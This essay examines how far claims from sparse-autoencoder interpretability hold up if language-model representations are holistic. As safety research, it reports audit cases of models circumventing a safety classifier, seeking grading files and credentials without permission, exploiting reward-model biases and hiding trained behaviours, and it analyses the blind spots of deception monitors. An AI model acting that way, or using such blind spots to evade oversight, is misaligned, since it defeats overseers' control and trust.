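Grindrod thinks that if features are not the parts of word meanings, the usual way of presenting them suggests atomism. Researchers fix the number of directions in advance, and a language model then labels each one separately. This produces a flat dictionary that gives little information about how its entries relate to one another.

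This is a fair criticism of a list of labels, but an SAE also has decoder directions, which can be near or far apart. Those for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, are close together. Grindrod then relies on this fact to put features in the same network as words. Each word or feature would be a node, with stronger connections between those closer in meaning. "King" could then be linked to the feature *royal* as well as to the word "queen", and neither link would be more basic than the other.

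Features are directions, and between any two directions there is always a third. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and Grindrod finds it hard to see how to draw a network with a node for each. Grindrod therefore requires features to be countable. Grindrod thinks that meanings are at least partly discrete even though the space is continuous, because it seems unlikely that there is a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, or between *Helen Keller* and *Jane Goodall*.

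A theory that compares meanings by their nearest neighbours needs features with gaps between them, which countability does not guarantee. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but none has a nearest neighbour, because there is always another fraction between any two. The days of the week seem to have the required gaps, since Llama 3.1 8B represents them as separate states even though they form a circle. Colours and quantities may not have such gaps.

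The network also depends on which dictionary supplies the features. If one SAE has latents for *blue* and *square* and a larger one has *blue square* instead, the word "navy" could have different neighbours in the two networks, even though the language model is the same. Because features far outnumber words, most of a word's neighbours might be features, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their latents. Fodor and Lepore's problem then returns within a single model, because the meaning of "navy" would depend on how the SAE was trained. A holist could avoid this by using only words as nodes, or only features that recur in many dictionaries.

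### Whether nearness makes meaning or reflects it

Grindrod's argument for holism rests mainly on how near representations are to each other. Atomists can explain this nearness too, since a network may store features with similar effects in similar directions. Those directions need not give the features their meanings, just as cities' positions on a map do not cause their climates, even though cities with similar climates are often close together.

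Suppose a model stores its input and output vectors separately, and we move the input vector for "queen" far away from the one for "king". "King" would lose a neighbour, but the model would process any text without the word "queen" exactly as before, because it would never look up the vector we moved. Nearness to "queen" therefore has no effect of its own on how the model handles "king" in such a text. That depends on how the later layers respond to the vector for "king".

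A holist can answer that meaning depends on more than a single text. Part of the meaning of "king" in the model may be how the model would process "the king and queen", and moving the vector for "queen" would change that. This reply is reasonable, but it bases meaning on how a representation relates to everything the model can do with it, and distances between vectors would be only a rough guide to those relations. That version of holism is closer to Smith's view that a latent's meaning is its use in the network.

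The claim that models learn only from text has also become weaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent activated on photographs of the bridge as well as on its name. An atomist could cite this as a link between the latent and the bridge itself, which Word2vec lacked.

The samples of labels support a narrower conclusion than holism. The 25 random latents came from five SAEs with about 82,000 latents in total. Even if none of the 25 had a basic meaning, up to 11 per cent of all the latents, or about 9,000, could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence. That might be plenty for a basic vocabulary. Automatic labels are also an uncertain guide to what a latent represents. Grindrod, for example, corrects one label for "growing".

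Highly specific features are mainly a problem for the decompositional view. An atomist who thinks that *salt* has its meaning independently can accept a latent for salt without expecting it to be part of anything else. Evidence would favour holism over atomism only if it showed that the meaning of the salt latent depends on other features, and a list of labels cannot show that.

### What stable features would change

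In March 2026, Grindrod argued that larger dictionaries move further away from basic meanings. The results Peng and colleagues published that October count against this as a general rule, because many general features survived as dictionaries grew, at least in the two embedding models they tested.

The theory behind these results also offers an answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about how to choose the dimensions of a space. The directions found by older methods, such as singular value decomposition, depended heavily on the texts used. Peng and colleagues note that critics had raised this objection to earlier proposals to explain knowledge of meaning with such methods. If a model met the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, its dimensions would be determined by the model itself rather than chosen by the researcher.

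Even if a unique dictionary exists, SAEs may not find it in practice. Nelson and colleagues write that researchers have little understanding of whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for a unique sparse description, and that the usual encoder may be too simple to find such a description.

Even a unique dictionary would establish only which dimensions to use. Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the dimensions their meanings, and the uniqueness proof would be the same whether those meanings came from causal links, relations to other features or use. A holist could even welcome stable features, because they would provide nodes for Grindrod's network that do not change from one SAE to another.

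Researchers could test this by building the network several times for one model, each time with a different dictionary, and checking whether words keep the same neighbours. If the neighbours stayed the same when the network included only the recurring features, the nearest-neighbour reply to Fodor and Lepore would work for features as well as for words. If the neighbours still changed, Grindrod's network would describe the SAE as much as the language model.

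## Which interpretability claims survive if representations are holistic

Holism could be true of a language model without changing anything that researchers measure. A latent could get its meaning from its relations to other latents and still have the same trigger, direction and effect in every text. Holism makes a practical difference only if these relations also change what activates the latent, which direction carries the concept, or how the latent affects later layers.

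Researchers use SAEs to support seven main kinds of claim, which vary widely in how much they depend on features keeping the same meaning across contexts. Claims about particular texts and interventions hardly depend on this at all, while claims about what a model lacks, or about everything it contains, depend on it heavily. Most of these broader claims are already doubtful for reasons unrelated to holism.

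### What a latent fires on

The most modest claim is that a latent fires on X in a given set of texts. This only records what happened, so it doesn't depend on any kind of context-freedom. Only extending the claim to new texts requires the latent to have the same trigger there.

Even an accurate description of when a latent activates may reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The judgments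 were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

A random network normally gives each word a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe. In the later layers of trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are, as well as how well their descriptions fit.

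In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values throughout training, and in another the encoder weights did. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their latents, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 for identifying concepts from a few latents, compared with 0.72.

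The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, the results show that an SAE can score well on these tests without having found the network's own features.

Records of what latents fire on can still be useful. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between acting on a concept already chosen and discovering new ones. For example, researchers can train an SAE on news headlines, pick out the latents that predict how many readers click, and label them. One label might suggest that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The researchers can then mark which headlines express surprise and test the idea without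 using the latent again. If the latent's trigger was unreliable, this test can expose the mistake, whereas if the latent were used as a detector, the same unreliability would directly cause errors.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a use that does depend on what makes a latent fire. Its detector records each latent's strongest activation in a document, uses these values to predict whether the text came from an AI, and lists the labels of the latents that contributed most as an explanation. If a latent fired on a new document in response to something other than what its label describes, the explanation would be wrong even if the prediction was right.

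### What a model represents and what it lacks

To show that a model represents X, researchers need evidence that its activations carry information about X and that the model uses this information. Whatever triggers the representation has to be the same across the texts that the claim covers. The claim can hold even if the model represents X with a family of directions instead of a single one, or if X has no independent meaning. For example, a model could represent Tuesday only in relation to the other days. If the trigger changes with context, researchers can claim only that the model represents X in contexts like those tested.

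The interpretability claims that survive may have to be narrow. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE latents to monitor training. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and distress and flagged transcripts on which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent. A Claude-based system then grouped these transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The researchers therefore used latents to decide which transcripts to read, without assuming that a "deception" latent fires only when the model deceives.

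In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded. In a separate investigation, a safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Latents for policy violations and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither, but natural-language descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The claim that the model represents a policy violation therefore survives, but it doesn't imply that the model knows it is misbehaving.

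Showing that a model does not represent X is much harder than showing that it does. A search through a dictionary would have to cover every form X could take, and the relevant latent would have to fire whenever X was present. If the direction for X changed with context, a search for one fixed direction could miss it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that such a search can fail even when the information is easy to read. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks, which are text added to get round a model's safety training. They tested their detectors on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

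A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single latent fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together did, but they scored lower than the probe on the new data. Someone who looked only for a "harmful intent" latent might have concluded that the model had no such concept.

Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or that the SAE may have missed or distorted some of the parts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also scored about 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE lost some information. None of these explanations requires holism. The negative claim survives only as the claim that a particular search did not find X, which is more informative if the same search found similar concepts known to be present.

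### A hypothetical deception monitor

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company monitors a model with a "deception" latent. The latent fires on 70 per cent of deceptive outputs (its recall), and 95 per cent of the outputs on which it fires are deceptive (its precision). The company tests it on 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of which are deceptive:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total | Share deceptive |
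|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 700 | 37 | 737 | 95% |
| Latent is silent | 300 | 8,963 | 9,263 | 3.2% |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

Before anyone checks the latent, the chance that an output is deceptive is 10 per cent. This rises to 95 per cent if the latent fires but falls only to 3.2 per cent if it does not. Firing multiplies the odds of deception by about 171, while not firing divides them by only about 3.3. The company would catch 700 deceptive outputs with few false alarms, but it could not treat the other 9,263 outputs as honest, because 300 of them are deceptive.

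The precision would be lower if deception were rarer. If 1,000 outputs in a million were deceptive and the latent fired on the same share of honest outputs as before, it would raise about 4,090 false alarms, and only 15 per cent of the outputs on which it fired would be deceptive. That is still far above the base rate of 0.1 per cent, so an output on which the latent fired would be worth reading, even though the model probably had not lied.

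The misses may also cluster in one kind of case. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 deceptive outputs report faked test results, and a more specific latent has absorbed all of them. The deception latent then misses these 200 and only 100 of the other 800. If it doesn't activate on a report of test results, that is no evidence that the results are real. If the company knows about the specific latent, it can monitor both. But if the model represented deception differently in each new context, the company would keep needing new latents and would not know which ones it lacked.

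Comparisons on real tasks give little reason to build such monitors from latents when labelled examples are available. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they selected whichever of five ordinary methods for classifying Gemma 2 9B's activations did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with classifiers based on small groups of latents added to the options.

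With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose latents for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Latents did not help overall when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. They also did not beat an ordinary probe in a direct comparison on data with deliberately wrong labels.

The researchers also changed the test data for eight tasks. In one, they trained a classifier to detect the phrase "living room" and then tested it on translated sentences. Classifiers that used latents often did worse on the changed data than an ordinary probe. One of the latents chosen for the "living room" task had a label about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant label improved the result slightly, so part of the problem was that the classifier relied on irrelevant latents. According to *Takeaways From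 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, better reconstruction may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness on such tasks.

Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect decomposition into understandable concepts might not make classifiers based on a few latents more reliable on new data. The comparisons test whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, and it could fail to help even if the network had atomic features. A DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs because it suggested they had failed to find the right concepts.

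### Causes and circuits

If an experiment shows that raising a latent causes Y on particular prompts, that finding holds even if the latent's meaning depends on context. The general claim that raising the latent causes Y is true only if the effect is the same in every context, and the wide variation in steering results is already a reason to doubt that.

In the Claude Mythos Preview audit, a latent for "unsafe and risky code" had a more complicated effect than its label suggests. Anthropic tested it on a transcript in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening the latent greatly reduced the searching, because the model stopped and declared the task unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach and worked on the task in ordinary ways.

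In some other settings, moderately strengthening a latent made misbehaviour more common, while strengthening it further made misbehaviour less common. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both a forbidden action and its badness. A small increase might make the model think of the action, while a large one triggers a refusal. If so, the latent could mean the same thing throughout and still have opposite effects at different strengths. We can still claim that the model refused more often at a particular strength on a particular transcript, but not that the latent makes the model reckless in general.

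A successful intervention on a direction also does not prove that the direction is one of the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested targeted edits to a model's knowledge, and their partly random SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

Circuit claims combine many causal claims, because a circuit is a set of latents, often in several layers, and their influences on one another and on the answer. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe work that traced how a language model adds 36 and 59. One latent represented a units digit of 5, another represented sums of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to 95. This explanation of one answer could be correct even if the same latents did something quite different in a poem. To conclude that the model generally adds this way, researchers would need to find the same influences across many sums.

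*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives another example of a local circuit. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. When the researchers traced how much different latents contributed to the answer, they found that latents for "ends in 91", which had become active before the tool returned its result, outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. This supports the explanation that, at least in this case, the model relied on an answer it had worked out itself.

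However, a circuit made of latents may be only one of several good descriptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can also be sparse when described in terms of the network's own neurons. A latent circuit can also leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It is therefore easier to defend calling a set of latents *a* circuit for an answer than calling it *the* circuit.

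### Complete lists and other models

The claim that a dictionary is a complete inventory of what a model represents is the most vulnerable of the seven to holism. It requires every entry to have a stable trigger, direction and effect. If the labels alone are supposed to give the model's concepts, it also requires each entry to have its meaning independently of the others. On a holist view, even a dictionary with no missing entries would leave out the relations that give those entries their meanings.

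SAEs can also fail to produce a complete list of features even when every feature is atomic. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, found only three features, although its reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

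When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs found mostly the common features and still explained 71 per cent of the variance. The claim that SAEs find some of a network's features survives, but they may miss the rare ones that matter most for safety.

A finding carries over to another model if the corresponding latent has the same trigger and effect there, even if its direction differs. Under strict holism, the two latents could not mean exactly the same thing, but an auditor rarely needs them to.

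A latent's causal effects can change even while a single model is being trained. Anthropic found that this often happened during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. This made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how strongly latents fired. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares sparse features across several models, links differences between the models to particular features, and tests these links with interventions. The interventions matter because a latent can have a familiar label but a new effect. Until researchers have checked both the label and the effect in a second model, a finding from the first is only a hypothesis about the second.

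The table summarises what each claim needs and what remains without it:

| Claim | Context-freedom it needs | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| This latent fires on X in these texts | None, but the same trigger for new texts | A record of the texts examined |
| The model represents X | Same trigger across the texts that the claim covers | The model represents X in contexts like those tested |
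| The model does not represent X | Same trigger and direction, plus a complete search | This search did not find X |
| Raising this latent causes Y | Same effect | It caused Y on these prompts at these strengths |
| These latents form the circuit behind an answer | None for one answer, but the same effect for a general procedure | A partial explanation of that answer |
| This list is a complete inventory | All four kinds | A useful but partial vocabulary |
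| This finding carries over to another model | Same trigger and effect in both models, and independent meaning only if the meanings must be identical | A hypothesis to test in the other model |

### Methods without a fixed dictionary

Supervised probes need labelled examples of one concept instead of a list of features. Researchers who use them assume that they know what to look for, that the labels are right, and that the pattern will hold in new contexts. With a linear probe, they also assume that one direction separates the cases, but that direction can be a mixture of many features. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent therefore does not show that the model has a single feature for harmful intent.

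A commenter on the DeepMind results made this point with an invented concept, "schmarmful intent", which is slightly different from harmful intent. If the model uses schmarmful intent, a probe trained on human labels will still find harmful intent. That is what a harm detector needs, but knowing about schmarmful intent would be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

Probes do not always work well. Anthropic built a probe to detect whether Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, using pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with natural-language descriptions of the activations.

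Natural-language decoding trains a language model to produce such descriptions. Some versions answer questions about activations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced these in December 2025 as activation oracles. A natural language autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, works without a question. One model turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error

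$$L = \|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2$$

where AV is the model that writes the text and AR is the one that reads it. This is like an SAE with sentences in place of a list of active latents. Sentences can express relations, so the same word can contribute differently in different descriptions, and no concept needs a fixed direction.

The method assumes instead that ordinary language can describe what the model represents and that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. The researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. The descriptions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, but they often contained false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a source that was not in the passage. Statements about general themes and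 statements that recurred across several tokens were more reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared natural language autoencoders with SAEs in an audit of a model they knew was misaligned. Its makers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. An AI agent tried to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. The agent could succeed with natural language autoencoders without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

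This result fits the holist complaint that a list of labels leaves out relations, but it is weak evidence for holism. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it started with what that model had learned, while the SAE learned only from activations on general text. Agents in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included documents about the biases. The dictionary here may therefore have simply lacked a feature for the missing idea. The autoencoder had gaps too, since versions trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

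In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. SAEs provided little benefit. Activation oracles were among the best tools that looked inside the models, but the best tools overall did not look inside. The most successful tool used a second AI to write varied openings for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

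Tools that helped the agent with models trained on documents describing a behaviour often made it less successful with models trained on demonstrations of that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. A poor result for SAEs in this test therefore does not mean that their latents contained no useful information.

Weight decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A component is a piece of what the network does, such as copying a name, so it need not correspond to a concept. Like an SAE, the method assumes additivity and sparsity, in this case that mechanisms add together and that few matter at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., 2025) recovered known mechanisms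 in toy models. If a large network's mechanisms depended heavily on one another, it might have no such simple decomposition.

### Whether safety needs a complete list

Smith and colleagues judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. They doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. But they think a good approximation might be enough to investigate strange behaviour or detect deception. Their team made SAEs a lower priority after the poor results on harmful intent and similar results elsewhere, but kept them for exploration.

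SAEs helped the researchers in that project find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, and they corrected the data before training their final probes. They needed the latent only to draw attention to the problem, which they could confirm by reading the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws.

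Marks agreed with a commenter who compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that need not be the only correct ones. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should already be useful. He expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases where no available data can separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model's answers could look the same whether it is telling people what it believes or what it thinks they believe.

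As an example, Marks cited earlier work on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender in people's biographies. Researchers removed latents that appeared to represent gender, without needing data that separated gender from the property they wanted to predict. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

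The opposing view is that safety assurance requires a complete and accurate account of a model's features. Marks calls this hope "enumerative safety", though he does not rely on it himself. A complete list of true units might show that a model has no dangerous features beyond those already found, which a partial list cannot do. This matters most for a model that behaves well in every test, because its behaviour would not reveal the features missing from a partial list.

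Even a complete list of a model's features would not guarantee safety. Researchers would still have to interpret every feature correctly and understand how the features work together. By Smith's argument about tacit representation, the list would also omit any goal the model pursued tacitly. If representations are holistic, a combination of harmless-looking features might also have a meaning that none of their labels describes.

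Someone who accepts incomplete methods can instead combine several, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In the hypothetical monitoring case, adding a second monitor that also caught 70 per cent of deceptive outputs would reduce the number missed from 300 to about 90 if the two monitors' misses were independent. If both monitors missed all 200 faked test results, and their other misses were independent, they would together miss about 212 deceptive outputs. Two SAEs with the same blind spot could therefore provide much less assurance than one SAE and a different kind of test.
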